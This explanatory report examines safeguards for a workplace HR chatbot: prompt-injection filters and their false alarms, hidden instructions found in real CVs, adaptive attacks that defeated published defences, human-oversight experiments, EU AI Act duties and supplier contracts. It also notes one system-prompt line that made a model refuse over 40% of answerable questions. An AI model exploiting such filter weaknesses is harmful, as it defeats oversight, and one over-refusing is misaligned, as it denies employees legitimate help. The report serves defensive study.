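Much lower false alarm rates are possible. Anthropic's two-stage system refused 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial. However, the system screens for requests for dangerous knowledge, which may be easier to distinguish from everyday questions than planted instructions are from ordinary ones.

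Another remedy is to check fewer inputs. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) points out that limiting checks to high-value decisions can raise the share of attacks among the cases checked. Suppose 15 of the company's 20 attacks arrive in the 500 documents that employees upload each month. A filter that had the same error rates but checked only uploads would flag 13 or 14 attacks and about five harmless documents, so roughly three-quarters of its alarms would be real. It would miss the five attacks that people type into the chat box, but those are less worrying because access control already limits what anyone can get by typing.

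### An employee reports harassment

A filter that looks for words common in attacks can also block harmless messages. Shire and Kim examined a simple word-counting classifier that treated "disregard", "guidelines" and "hidden", among other words, as strong signs of an attack. An employee reporting harassment could use all three: "My manager keeps sending me sexual messages. He told me to disregard the complaints guidelines and keep this hidden from HR." *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that adding a single word of this kind to harmless text raised refusals by 40–50%.

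If the filter blocks her message, she may conclude that the company doesn't want to know. The 1% in the calculation is an average, and the errors probably fall mostly on people who write about secrecy, orders and broken rules. In HR these are often the people with the most serious problems.

Shire and Kim measured this effect on 872 harmless messages from public datasets, all on topics such as security or instructions to AI systems. Their best filter flagged 31% of them, compared with about 1% of ordinary harmless messages. The test was deliberately hard, so the 31% is not an estimate of the rate for an HR chatbot. Changing the threshold would not have solved the problem, because the filter gave many of the 872 messages scores near the maximum.

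The researchers then retrained the filter with 419 extra examples of harmless text that looked suspicious. False alarms fell from 48% to 0.1% on test messages written in the same style, but barely changed on messages from public datasets, from 31.4% to 31.0%. The company could easily overestimate such an improvement if HR staff invented complaints, retrained the filter on some and tested it on others, because the filter might pass while still blocking complaints in employees' own words. Anonymised real messages would make a better test, and they should include German ones, since Shire and Kim used only English.

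Many chatbots also have a filter for offensive content, which can block the same employee because she mentions sexual messages. Moveworks, which sells an AI assistant for workplaces, acknowledges in its documentation that its default filter can be too broad for HR enquiries, such as questions about harassment policy. Moveworks lets administrators list topics the assistant may discuss. Microsoft lets organisations turn off Copilot's harmful-content filter for people whose work requires it, such as investigators. The defence against prompt injection stays on.

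When a typed message triggers an alarm, the safest response is usually to disable the chatbot's tools but let the conversation continue. The chatbot can still explain how to make a complaint, and the application can display the name and number of someone in HR. The alarm should not send the employee's message to a general IT mailbox, where a friend of the manager might read it.

### False alarms on the company's own data

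Filters that screen the results of tool calls can raise false alarms on text that contains no suspicious words. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran 15 filters on the records and short confirmations that software returns to a model, taken from two standard tests for AI agents. Liu carried out the correct tool calls without any attack, so every alarm was false. Some filters flagged nothing, while one flagged more than 90% of the results in one of the tests. A filter called PIGuard gave the message "Password updated" the highest possible score for an attack.

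A filter's performance on ordinary prose was a poor guide to its performance on tool results. One widely available filter from ProtectAI flagged 1.2% of business emails, but 30% of the tool results in one test and 67% in the other. At the invented company, a filter like this might let every policy document through but block the tool result containing an employee's leave balance.

Published scores for catching attacks were no more reliable. Liu set each filter's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless text. PIGuard then caught 95% of the attacks in a collection of emails, tables and code, but its training data had included material from that collection. It caught only 2% and 53% of the attacks in the tool results of two agent tests. The best filter for tool results caught 82% and 100% of the attacks in those two tests, with almost no false alarms, but only 38% of the attacks in the collection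 of emails, tables and code.

Liu advises developers to measure false alarms on their own application's data and count how many tasks would fail. The company can easily do this by looking up a few hundred leave balances, running the filter on the results and counting the alarms, all of which will be false.

Language models used as judges to detect attacks also need to be tested for false alarms. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), based on a public contest to attack an email assistant, reports a later test of the contest's defences on 1,000 real workplace emails. The trained classifier raised no false alarms, while the language model used as a judge flagged 5% of the emails.

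### Hidden text in real CVs

Most research on filters uses attacks that researchers wrote. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looks for real ones in 196,682 CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, some dating back to 2019. The researchers searched for text that software would extract from the file but a human reader would not see.

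Such text appeared in 2,030 CVs, about 1% of the total. In the larger of the two datasets, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The researchers suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of detection caused the decline.

More than 90% of the CVs in this 1% contained only hidden keywords, such as skills copied from the job advertisement. The researchers count this as prompt injection, although keywords do not instruct a model to do anything. Applicants were already using them in 2019, presumably to fool ordinary keyword searches. The reported shares imply that about 140 CVs, or roughly one in 1,400, contained hidden instructions. The study did not examine whether the hidden text helped anyone get an interview.

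Three general-purpose filters did badly when the team tested them on 10,000 CVs, 100 of which contained hidden text. PromptArmor caught seven of the 100 and PromptGuard caught five, and about half of their alarms were false. DataSentinel caught 87, but it flagged nearly every CV. Only 0.9% of its alarms were real, slightly below the 1% expected from picking CVs at random.

The test put the first two at a disadvantage because they look for instructions, and most of the hidden text was keywords. A text filter can't distinguish a list of skills hidden from human readers from one they can see.

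Two detectors built for CVs did much better because they checked whether a person could see the text. One uses simple rules to find invisible text, then has a language model judge only those passages. An estimated 86% of its alarms were real, and it cost about a hundredth of a cent per CV. The other has a model compare an image of each page with the extracted text. About 93% of its alarms were real, but it cost 134 times as much and took 25 seconds per CV, compared with just over one second for the first.

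The researchers checked 100 of the CVs that both detectors had flagged, and all 100 contained deliberately hidden text. They found no such text in 100 CVs that neither detector had flagged. But that group contained more than 61,000 CVs, so the detectors could still have missed several hundred.

The invented company could use the cheaper method to check uploaded brochures for hidden text. An honest training provider rarely has a reason to include text that customers can't see, so the check would catch the hidden line about the employee's salary without recognising its wording. It would not catch a visible instruction, and an employee could also overlook one on page 14.

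### Determined attackers and a theoretical limit

The attacks in the CVs were simple, and the team found none optimised by computer. Defences have a poor record against attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated 12 published defences, with attack success rates above 90% for most of them.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some language models cannot be fully protected by any filter much faster than the model, because such a filter cannot tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof relies on an assumption from cryptography that certain calculations take a long time and nobody can find a short cut. The model has enough time to do such a calculation and find a meaning in the prompt, but the filter does not. Filters are usually much faster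 than the model, since a filter as slow and expensive as the model would double the cost of every message.

The theorem shows that such models exist, though not that the model behind an HR chatbot is one of them. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but they point out that security weaknesses that seemed contrived have led to real thefts, including one of more than $60 million in cryptocurrency in 2016.

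The result gives the invented company good reason to distrust any supplier who guarantees that a small, fast filter will stop every harmful prompt to any model. It does not show that the chatbot must be unsafe. The proof applies only where harmful prompts can be disguised as one of a great variety of harmless ones, which is possible in free conversation but not in a form with two dates and a type of leave. The result also does not affect the database rule that keeps Jonas from reading his colleagues' salaries, because that rule does not depend on recognising harmful prompts.

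Ball and colleagues prove a similar limit for filters on a model's output, but they note that such filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. This is true of some harms in HR. For example, ordinary code can reliably find links in an answer that lead outside the company and remove them.

### What filters are good for

Filters are most useful against attacks that take little effort and are repeated many times. If the training provider's brochure reaches 300 employees and one of them reports it, the company can add the hidden line to its phrase list within minutes and block the other copies. Checking documents in bulk is also affordable. The cheaper CV detector would need about $20 and 75 hours of computing time to check the nearly 200,000 CVs.

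Filters for known attack patterns can also provide early warning. When 98% of alarms are false, a single one is weak evidence of an attack, but 12 in one morning about documents from the same sender are worth investigating. The application should count alarms by source and alert someone when the number jumps. Correia and colleagues recommend logs, automatic alerts for human review and a prepared plan for incidents. In their search, they found no academic study of such monitoring for prompt injection, so there is little evidence on how well it works.

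Finally, filters can preserve evidence. Both CV detectors marked the passage that triggered the alarm, so reviewers could check it without reading the whole document. For the brochure, the log should keep the file, the passage, the time and any tool calls that followed. Investigators can then check who else uploaded it and whether the chatbot disclosed anything. Because most alarms are false, the log will also contain harassment complaints and details of illnesses. Only a few named people should be able to open it, and they should delete harmless entries as soon as they have checked them.

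## Does human oversight catch what the software misses?

A filter can flag an employee's message that her manager is harassing her, but questioning him or protecting her takes a person with time and authority.

### Five forms of oversight

HR staff at the invented company could oversee the chatbot in five ways. The deadlines in the table are suggestions.

| Form | Who does it | What that person sees | How fast |
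|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over sensitive cases | A trained HR adviser, with a deputy | The employee's message, if she agrees to pass it on | Within one working day, or at once if someone is in danger |
| Approval before an action | An HR officer responsible for that kind of record | The exact change, the employee's own words and the rule that applies | Within two working days, and always before the change takes effect |
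| Checking a sample of conversations | A policy expert for each country | The question, the answer, the documents behind it and any tool calls | Every week |
| Complaints and correction | Someone who had no part in the original decision | The complaint, the log and the personnel record | A reply within a week; an urgent error the same day |
| Switching off | An HR manager or IT engineer on duty | Alarms, recent complaints and a switch for each function | Within minutes |

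The chatbot should offer to hand over conversations about harassment, illness or dismissal to HR staff, but it will not recognise every such case. A permanent "Talk to HR" button lets employees decide for themselves when to contact a person. The screen should name the person who will read the message.

HR approval can catch mistakes that employees miss when they confirm their own requests. An employee who asks to work three days a week may not know how the change affects her leave entitlement, but an HR officer should. Ordinary leave requests don't need HR approval because managers already decide on them. If each of the 5,000 employees files six requests a year, HR would have to check 2,500 a month, which takes 83 hours at two minutes each. Checking only the 3% that are unusual, such as requests for unpaid leave, would take two and a half hours a month.

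Reading a sample of conversations can reveal wrong answers that nobody complained about. Suppose the chatbot has 20,000 conversations a month and HR reads 200 of them at random. If 2% contain a wrong answer, the sample has a 98% chance of including at least one. If only one in 1,000 does, the chance falls to 18%, although 20 conversations a month still contain a wrong answer. HR can improve the odds by sampling particular topics. If all 20 errors occur among 1,000 conversations about carrying over leave, drawing the 200 from those raises the chance to about 99%.

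Employees report the errors they notice, but often late. The employee in Dublin may discover only in January that her unused days have gone. HR should then correct her record and the document or setting that caused the error, and search the log for others who got the same answer. Few people will complain about an error in their favour, so those errors have to be caught in the sample.

The off switch should work separately for each function. If the chatbot starts filing leave for the wrong dates, the engineer can disable filing and keep policy answers running. The engineer will use the switch sooner if employees can still file leave through an ordinary web form.

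### What does a reviewer need?

Reviewers need to know the subject. Someone who handles German leave may approve a fluent answer about Irish leave without noticing that it is wrong. Reviewers also need time, because in ten seconds they can check an answer's tone but not whether it matches the policy.

A human reviewer needs information that does not come from the model. Roy and colleagues' hiring audit showed that a model's explanations can be as wrong as its decisions. The screen should therefore show the original policy and the database record next to the chatbot's answer.

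Authority means she can reverse an action or switch off a function without first asking the person who runs the chatbot project. That person may have promised the board that the chatbot would save money.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, because reviewers who almost never find an error may stop looking for one. They could therefore get worse at catching errors as the chatbot improves. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

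The company can estimate how many errors the reviewer misses by planting wrong answers in the weekly sample. If it plants 20 and she finds 14, she catches about 70% of errors. If she also finds seven real errors, the sample probably contained about ten real ones. The estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, so HR should copy them from past complaints rather than invent them. Planting errors also ensures that every sample contains some for the reviewer to find.

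### Can a rule requiring oversight do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green writes that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably correct an algorithm's errors and biases, or make up for its inflexibility. He argues that rules that assume effective oversight therefore give decision-makers a false sense of security, so they adopt algorithms more readily. Such rules also make vendors and policymakers less accountable when an algorithm does harm, he argues.

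The same could happen at the invented company. Managers might let the chatbot process requests for parental leave because "HR approves everything". If an employee then loses a month of leave, the managers can blame the HR officer who clicked "approve", even though they gave her 400 requests to check that day.

In a reply to Green, The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* accepts much of Green's evidence but draws a different conclusion, that the law should require tests of whether oversight works in each application. It points out that oversight sometimes works. Drivers have taken over from self-driving cars in danger, British child welfare experts have corrected wrong advice from an algorithm, and millions of people have spotted false statements by ChatGPT. It also reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after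 they had used the algorithm repeatedly and been told how it worked.

Others defend human oversight for reasons that have little to do with catching errors. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, links oversight to fairness, in which it includes accountability and empathy as well as freedom from bias. An employee who reports harassment may want a person to listen even if the chatbot's advice was faultless. This is a good reason to hand sensitive cases to a person, but it does not justify counting an untested approval step as protection against wrong answers.

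Green's objection therefore still applies wherever nobody has measured how many errors the overseers catch. The company could measure this with the planted errors, and a catch rate of 10% would be a reason to withdraw the function or redesign the review.

### Two experiments on hiring

Most experiments on oversight in HR concern hiring. In one survey, cited in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they reject nobody without human review. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such reviews work when the AI is biased.

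In one experiment, 528 people chose among candidates for 16 occupations. Each participant received a job description and five CVs: two from white men, two from Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and one from an unqualified candidate, included to disguise the study's purpose. Some participants decided alone, while others received recommendations from a simulated AI with no racial bias, a moderate bias or a severe one.

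HR Dive reports that people who worked alone or with a neutral AI picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI was moderately biased, people's choices leaned the same way. When it was severely biased, their choices were only slightly less biased than the AI's. This tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output is called automation bias.

Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, got a partly different result in an experiment with HR and banking professionals. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first recruited 274 people in Italy and 254 in Germany as "applicants". For the hiring part, these people added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. For the banking part, they played a game in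 which they decided how much of a loan to repay.

The team then trained two models for each part to predict who would do well. The "generic" model used gender and nationality, and the "fair" one did not. Finally, 1,411 professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from the fair model and 477 had advice from the generic one. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

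Even when the model's advice clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. The warning made no visible difference, since they followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one.

Even this weak influence changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic model, which strongly favoured men and to a lesser extent Germans, they discriminated against women and Italians. Their own preferences affected their choices about equally in all three groups.

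The two studies differ on how closely people follow AI advice. Gaudeul and colleagues describe their result as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The tasks may explain part of the difference, because predicting who can add up numbers is unusual in hiring and may have made the professionals trust their own judgement. In both studies, though, biased advice shifted decisions towards the bias, and human review did not reverse the shift.

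Afterwards, Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether a decision had been right.

### What transfers to a chatbot that answers questions?

Human oversight should work better for policy questions than for hiring decisions. A hiring decision rarely has one correct answer, and discrimination may be visible only across many decisions, so a reviewer who sees a single pair of applicants cannot tell whether the AI prefers men. The carry-over rule for Dublin, however, is written in a document, and a reviewer who has that document can check the AI's answer against it.

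Employees usually ask the chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, so they are less able than an HR officer to notice an error. The company should therefore not count them as its overseers.

Some biases would be as hard to see in a chatbot as in hiring. For example, the chatbot might give women fuller answers about parental leave than men, even though every answer is correct. HR would have to compare a few hundred answers by group to notice, which fits the advice of Gaudeul and colleagues to monitor outcomes as well as individual decisions. The interviews are also relevant to complaints, because an HR officer who sees herself as the company's representative may defend a doubtful answer that saves it money. Complaints should go to someone whose duties include considering the employee's side.

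*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at IBM that directly tested oversight on HR questions. Thirty-four employees wrote replies to questions about matters such as maternity leave, vacation and hotel bookings. For each question, they had the relevant HR document, which averaged 555 words, and a reply suggested by a language model. Each employee completed eight tasks, for a total of 272, and the suggestion was wrong in half of them. The instructions included a warning that the AI might be inaccurate.

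Participants used at least part of the suggestion in 92% of tasks where it was right and 13% where it was wrong. They did far better than one might expect from the hiring results or Anthropic's experiment. Having the document open probably helped. Having to submit a written reply may also have helped, whereas Anthropic's testers only had to click.

Some of the remaining mistakes were strange. An employee had asked about using the corporate credit card for a private hotel stay, and the model suggested "Yes of course". One participant kept this sentence and added the correct rule, which requires a personal card, so the reply contradicted itself. Another first wrote that the information was not available, which was correct or at least harmless, but then saw the model's false suggestion and adopted it.

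The researchers also tried three "cognitive forcing functions", which are changes to the screen meant to make people think before they accept a suggestion. One made participants write their own reply first, another made them read the document first, and the third highlighted passages in the document that resembled the suggestion. None significantly reduced the harm from wrong suggestions. With 34 people divided among three versions, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

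Replies scored an average of 5.77 on six yes-or-no quality criteria when the suggestion was right and 4.34 when it was wrong. The wrong suggestions always came with the same four questions, which may have been harder, and this could explain part of the gap. The maternity question, for example, had no answer in its document, and the ideal reply was to send the employee to her manager.

Fewer than a quarter of the participants worked in HR, and the model was an older one with conspicuous errors. A current model's mistakes would be rarer and perhaps harder to spot. In Hossain and colleagues' later study of approval screens, reviewers approved fewer unsafe actions when the screen showed them more facts, which is a more promising result for design than those from the forcing functions.

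### HR experts before launch

People can also catch errors before any employee sees them. *Towards Optimizing and Evaluating a Retrieval Augmented QA Chatbot using LLMs* (Afzal, Kowsik and colleagues, 2024) describes how the software company SAP involved its HR experts while building a chatbot with the Technical University of Munich. The ten most common questions included "Where do I see how much leave I have left?" and "Can I cancel a leave request?"

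The experts curated about 48,000 questions with model answers and corrected the logs of an earlier chatbot, which supplied another 41,000 real questions. While the developers refined the prompt, the experts checked answers in batches of 10 to 100, and the developers fixed the main problems before each new batch. At the end, one expert rated 100 answers from each of three models on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-4 scored 4.41 for truthfulness and 4.11 for usability, while the version of ChatGPT then available scored 4.09 and 3.32.

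The experts also helped explain why the two search methods ranked the expected article first for only 22% and 11% of questions. They confirmed that many articles were nearly identical and differed only by region or type of employee, so the "wrong" article might still contain the right answer. For the employee in Dublin, however, the region matters. SAP's developers added filters for country and employment status, which are more reliable than depending on a reviewer to notice the wrong country.

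The team also had language models score the answers. The models' average scores were similar to the expert's, but agreement on individual answers was weak. Automatic scoring may therefore show which of two models is generally better, but miss an answer that causes an employee to lose leave. Only one expert scored the answers, so the team could not check whether a colleague would have agreed with the expert's scores.

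Newer models have overtaken those in the SAP project, but the 2026 tests by Axetorn and colleagues show that the scoring problem remains. The invented company should let experts write and correct its test questions, and use automatic scores to choose which answers the experts read first.

### When does the EU treat an HR chatbot as high-risk?

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In employment, Annex III (point 4) lists these as systems used for recruitment, such as filtering applications or evaluating candidates, and systems used to make decisions on working conditions, promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks based on personal behaviour or traits, or monitor performance.

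A chatbot that only answers policy questions does none of this. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* also distinguishes answering employees' general questions from ranking job applicants. But it warns that "It is just a chatbot" is not a legal analysis, and advises companies to write down why they consider a system high-risk or not.

| What the chatbot does | High-risk? | Reason |
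|---|---|---|
| Answers policy questions and shows leave balances | Probably not | It gives information and evaluates nobody |
| Files a leave request for the manager to decide | Probably not | It passes on the request without a recommendation |
| Assigns shifts according to employees' past absences | Yes | It allocates work by individual behaviour |
| Recommends employees for promotion | Yes | It influences a decision about their careers |
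| Ranks job applicants | Yes | It evaluates candidates |

These classifications follow the Act and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that classification in employment depends mainly on whether the system materially influences a decision. A manager's final signature does not change the classification. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that the draft treats two systems that work together as one, such as a chatbot that collects information and a program that ranks people.

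Listed uses that pose no significant risk, such as narrow procedural tasks, are exempt unless the system profiles people. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines*.

### What the Act asks for, and from when

Under the Act, a "provider" is whoever develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. For a chatbot, this is usually the application developer. If the invented company's IT department built the chatbot, the company is both provider and deployer. An employer can also become a provider by using a general tool for a high-risk purpose, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) explains.

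Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The provider must also help the overseer stay aware of automation bias. The Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests that this awareness may have little effect, since professionals who knew that a model might lead them to discriminate followed it as often as they followed a fair model.

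Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers' main duty is to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and inform employees and their representatives before using it at work. The article does not mention time for oversight, although "support" could reasonably include it. IAPP adds that an organisation chart is not evidence of oversight. A log of the reviewers' decisions and their results on planted errors would be more convincing.

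Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the wording of either article or the employment entry in Annex III. Uses that depend on product safety law have until 2 August 2028.

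The rules will apply to systems already in service before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If the invented company introduced a tool for ranking applicants in November 2027 and did not significantly change its design, Articles 14 and 26 would not apply to the tool. The applicants would face the same risk as those ranked by a tool introduced a month later, so the company should not treat the legal date as the date when oversight becomes necessary.

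The chatbot is probably not high-risk, but Article 4 already requires providers and deployers to support "AI literacy", the knowledge that staff need to use AI sensibly. Since the 2026 amendment, companies no longer have to ensure a particular level of knowledge. At the invented company, HR staff could spend a useful hour of training checking 20 real chatbot answers, five of them wrong, against the policies.

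## What can contracts with suppliers secure?

The company needs enforceable promises from its suppliers about matters its own staff cannot control. An HR officer can correct a wrong answer, but she cannot delete an employee's question from a model provider's server or stop the provider from changing the model.

### The chain from provider to employee

Suppose the invented company bought its chatbot from an outside vendor. Three sets of agreements then connect the four parties:

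1. Model provider and vendor: the provider's business terms and a data processing agreement cover the price, the permitted uses and what the provider may do with the text it receives.
2. Vendor and employer: a service contract, with its own data processing agreement, covers what the chatbot has to do, who repairs it and who pays for damage.
3. Employer and employee: the employment contract, a privacy notice and workplace rules cover how the company uses her data and what she may type. In Germany, an agreement with the works council, which represents the staff, usually adds further rules.

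The employer has no contract with the model provider. If the provider keeps employees' questions too long, the employer has to complain to the vendor, which can enforce only the terms in its own contract with the provider. Real supply chains may include further firms, such as a cloud company that resells the model. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that such chains are often far more complex than the roles defined in the AI Act.

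Employers also need to make their own rules clear to staff. For *I Always Felt that Something Was Wrong*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 professionals in fields such as law, healthcare and IT about their use of language models. Many distorted or omitted details in their prompts for fear of leaks, and they lacked guidance written for these tools. An employee who gave an HR chatbot false details to protect herself could easily get a wrong answer. Hu and colleagues also argue that it is unclear whether the user, the organisation or the model provider is responsible for a breach, but this is a premise of their study, not a finding from the interviews.

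### What each party controls

Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies and 12 regulatory documents to work out who is answerable when a language-model application causes harm. Their Layered Accountability Architecture Framework has four layers, ordered by distance from the model: the model itself, the application, human review, and governance. Each party controls certain things and can produce certain records. Applied to the wrong carry-over answer in Dublin, the framework looks like this:

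| Party | What it controls | Records it can produce | What they show about the Dublin answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Training, weights and new releases | Model documentation and test reports | Which version was in service that day |
| Vendor | Prompts, retrieval, tools and filters | Application logs and reasons for design choices | Why the search returned the German policy |
| Employer | Rules of use, roles and the power to overrule | Policies, lists of duties and audit records | Who was responsible for Irish leave |
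| HR reviewer | Professional judgement on individual answers | Review notes and sign-offs | Whether anyone had checked the answer |

The employer can set rules for its own staff and for how the application works, but it has no authority over the model provider. It can only choose another model, negotiate terms or rely on regulation. According to Chaturvedi and colleagues, accountability most often breaks down at this boundary between employer and provider.

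Nobody has yet tested the framework in a real deployment. It also assumes that a person reads each output before acting on it, but a chatbot that files leave requests acts without that review. The vendor's logs therefore have to record actions as well as text. Model documentation alone is not enough, because it describes a release, and the running system may have changed since.

### What the law requires in writing

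The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the invented company's chatbot whether or not it is high-risk. It treats the employer as the "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data, and the vendor as a "processor", which handles the data on the employer's behalf. Article 28 requires a written contract between them, which may be electronic. The contract must describe the data and the purpose, and it must oblige the vendor to:

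- use the data only on the employer's documented instructions;
- keep the data secure and confidential;
- involve another processor only with the employer's written authorisation, and impose the same data protection duties on it;
- help the employer respond to data breaches and to employees who ask to see or delete their data;
- delete or return the data when the service ends;
- prove that it complies, and allow audits.

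The model provider is usually one of these further processors. If the provider fails to meet its data protection duties, the vendor remains fully liable to the employer. A supplier that uses employees' questions for its own purposes, such as improving a model it sells to others, becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis.

For high-risk systems only, the AI Act also requires a written agreement between the provider and the suppliers of the system's models, tools and components. The agreement must specify what information, technical access and other help the provider will get (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*, as amended in July 2026). Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, except suppliers of general-purpose models. Like the oversight duties, this requirement does not apply to employment uses until December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI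 Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

The invented company could need such an agreement if it turned the chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants, because it would then become the provider of a high-risk system. The original vendor would have to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. These duties do not apply if the vendor has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Such a clause in the vendor's terms could therefore leave the company with all of a provider's duties but no right to the vendor's help.

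*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) turns those duties into a checklist, developed with a bank, for a recruitment system built on another firm's model. The checklist has 94 items and 488 questions, including whether errors in an outside system could cause faults in the bank's own.

The firm that builds the recruitment system has to show that it complies, even if it knows little about the underlying model. Under the AI Act, the model provider gives this firm only a high-level description and reserves the fuller documentation for the authorities. The firm's written agreement with the provider is supposed to secure the missing information. The EU's AI Office can publish voluntary template terms for such agreements, but Punzi and colleagues reported in November 2026 that it had not yet done so.

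In the meantime, companies can borrow from the EU's model contractual clauses for AI, which experts drafted for public buyers in 2023 with support from the European Commission. A 2025 update has a full version for high-risk systems and a light one for others. The clauses leave liability and payment to the rest of the contract. The Society for Computers and Law, a British association, also offers sample clauses.

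### Seven terms for an HR chatbot

| Term | What to agree | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| No training on employee data | Neither the vendor nor its suppliers may use questions, documents or answers to train a model | A later model reveals an employee's salary to a stranger |
| Retention and deletion | A limit in days that covers logs, backups and temporary copies | A break-in exposes years of questions about illness |
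| Subcontractors | A current list, notice of additions and a right to object | A firm that nobody has checked receives personnel data |
| Version changes | Notice and time for testing | The chatbot starts giving wrong answers about leave overnight |
| Incident reporting | A deadline in hours and a named contact | The company learns of a leak from the newspaper |
| Audit rights | An independent report each year, and an inspection after a serious incident | A supplier breaks its promises unnoticed |
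| Liability and indemnity | Who pays for which losses, and up to what amount | The company bears the cost of the vendor's programming error |

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, for example when an employee sues the company over the vendor's mistake. The audit report may include certification to a security standard, which is more informative if it covers the chatbot as well as the vendor's head office.

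Deleting conversations can conflict with the need for evidence. If the provider deletes the only copy of a conversation after 30 days and the employee complains later, nobody can check what the chatbot said. The company can keep the log in its own system, with access for a few named people, and the contract can require the provider to delete its copy early.

Reporting deadlines add up along the supply chain. If the provider has 48 hours to inform the vendor and the vendor has another 48 to inform the employer, four days may pass before the employer hears of a leak. Once the employer learns of a breach, the GDPR normally gives it 72 hours to notify the authorities, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The GDPR requires processors to report "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of hours, so the contract should set one.

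### A sample clause on version changes

The invented company's lawyers could start from this wording:

> The Supplier shall list in Annex 1 the exact version of every foundation model the chatbot uses. The Supplier shall give the Customer 30 days' written notice before changing a model version, its settings or the system prompt, and shall let the Customer test the change during that time. If the changed chatbot fails the tests in Annex 2, the Customer may keep the earlier version for 90 days or end this contract without charge. The Supplier may make an urgent security change at once, but shall inform the Customer within one working day.

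The clause requires an exact version because a general product name may refer to whichever model is newest. It also covers the system prompt because small changes to it can have large effects. In *OffTopicEval*, one added line made a model reject more than 40% of the questions it should have answered.

Annex 2 would contain a pass mark and the company's questions about German and Irish leave, so that the company and the supplier need not argue about whether the chatbot has become worse. The exception for security changes lets the supplier fix a known flaw without waiting a month.

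The right to keep the earlier version is the hardest to deliver. The vendor can grant it only if the model provider keeps that version running, so the vendor needs a similar promise from the provider. If the vendor cannot get one, the company still has the right to end the contract.

### What will suppliers accept?

Negotiated contracts are rarely public, so there is little direct evidence of what AI suppliers agree to. The indirect evidence suggests that customers are in a weak negotiating position. Punzi and colleagues point out that model providers have expertise, computing power and bargaining power that the firms building on their models typically cannot match. Chaturvedi and colleagues add that a deployer typically cannot compel a provider to announce updates, and has to rely on notification clauses and regulation.

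A company with 5,000 staff will probably have to accept a large model provider's standard terms. It may have more influence over a small vendor for which it is an important customer. The company should ask for the seven terms before it chooses a vendor, because its influence shrinks once the chatbot is in daily use.

### What can a customer verify?

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies on the security of rented language models. It defines a customer as getting the model in the contract if *D*(*S*(*x*), *M*(*x*)) ≤ *ε* for every request *x*. *M*(*x*) is the range of outputs that the agreed model would produce, with their probabilities, and *S*(*x*) is the same for whatever the provider actually runs. *D* is an agreed measure of the difference between them, and *ε* is a small allowance for harmless variation, such as differences between types of hardware.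 The bill must also match the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the service processed.

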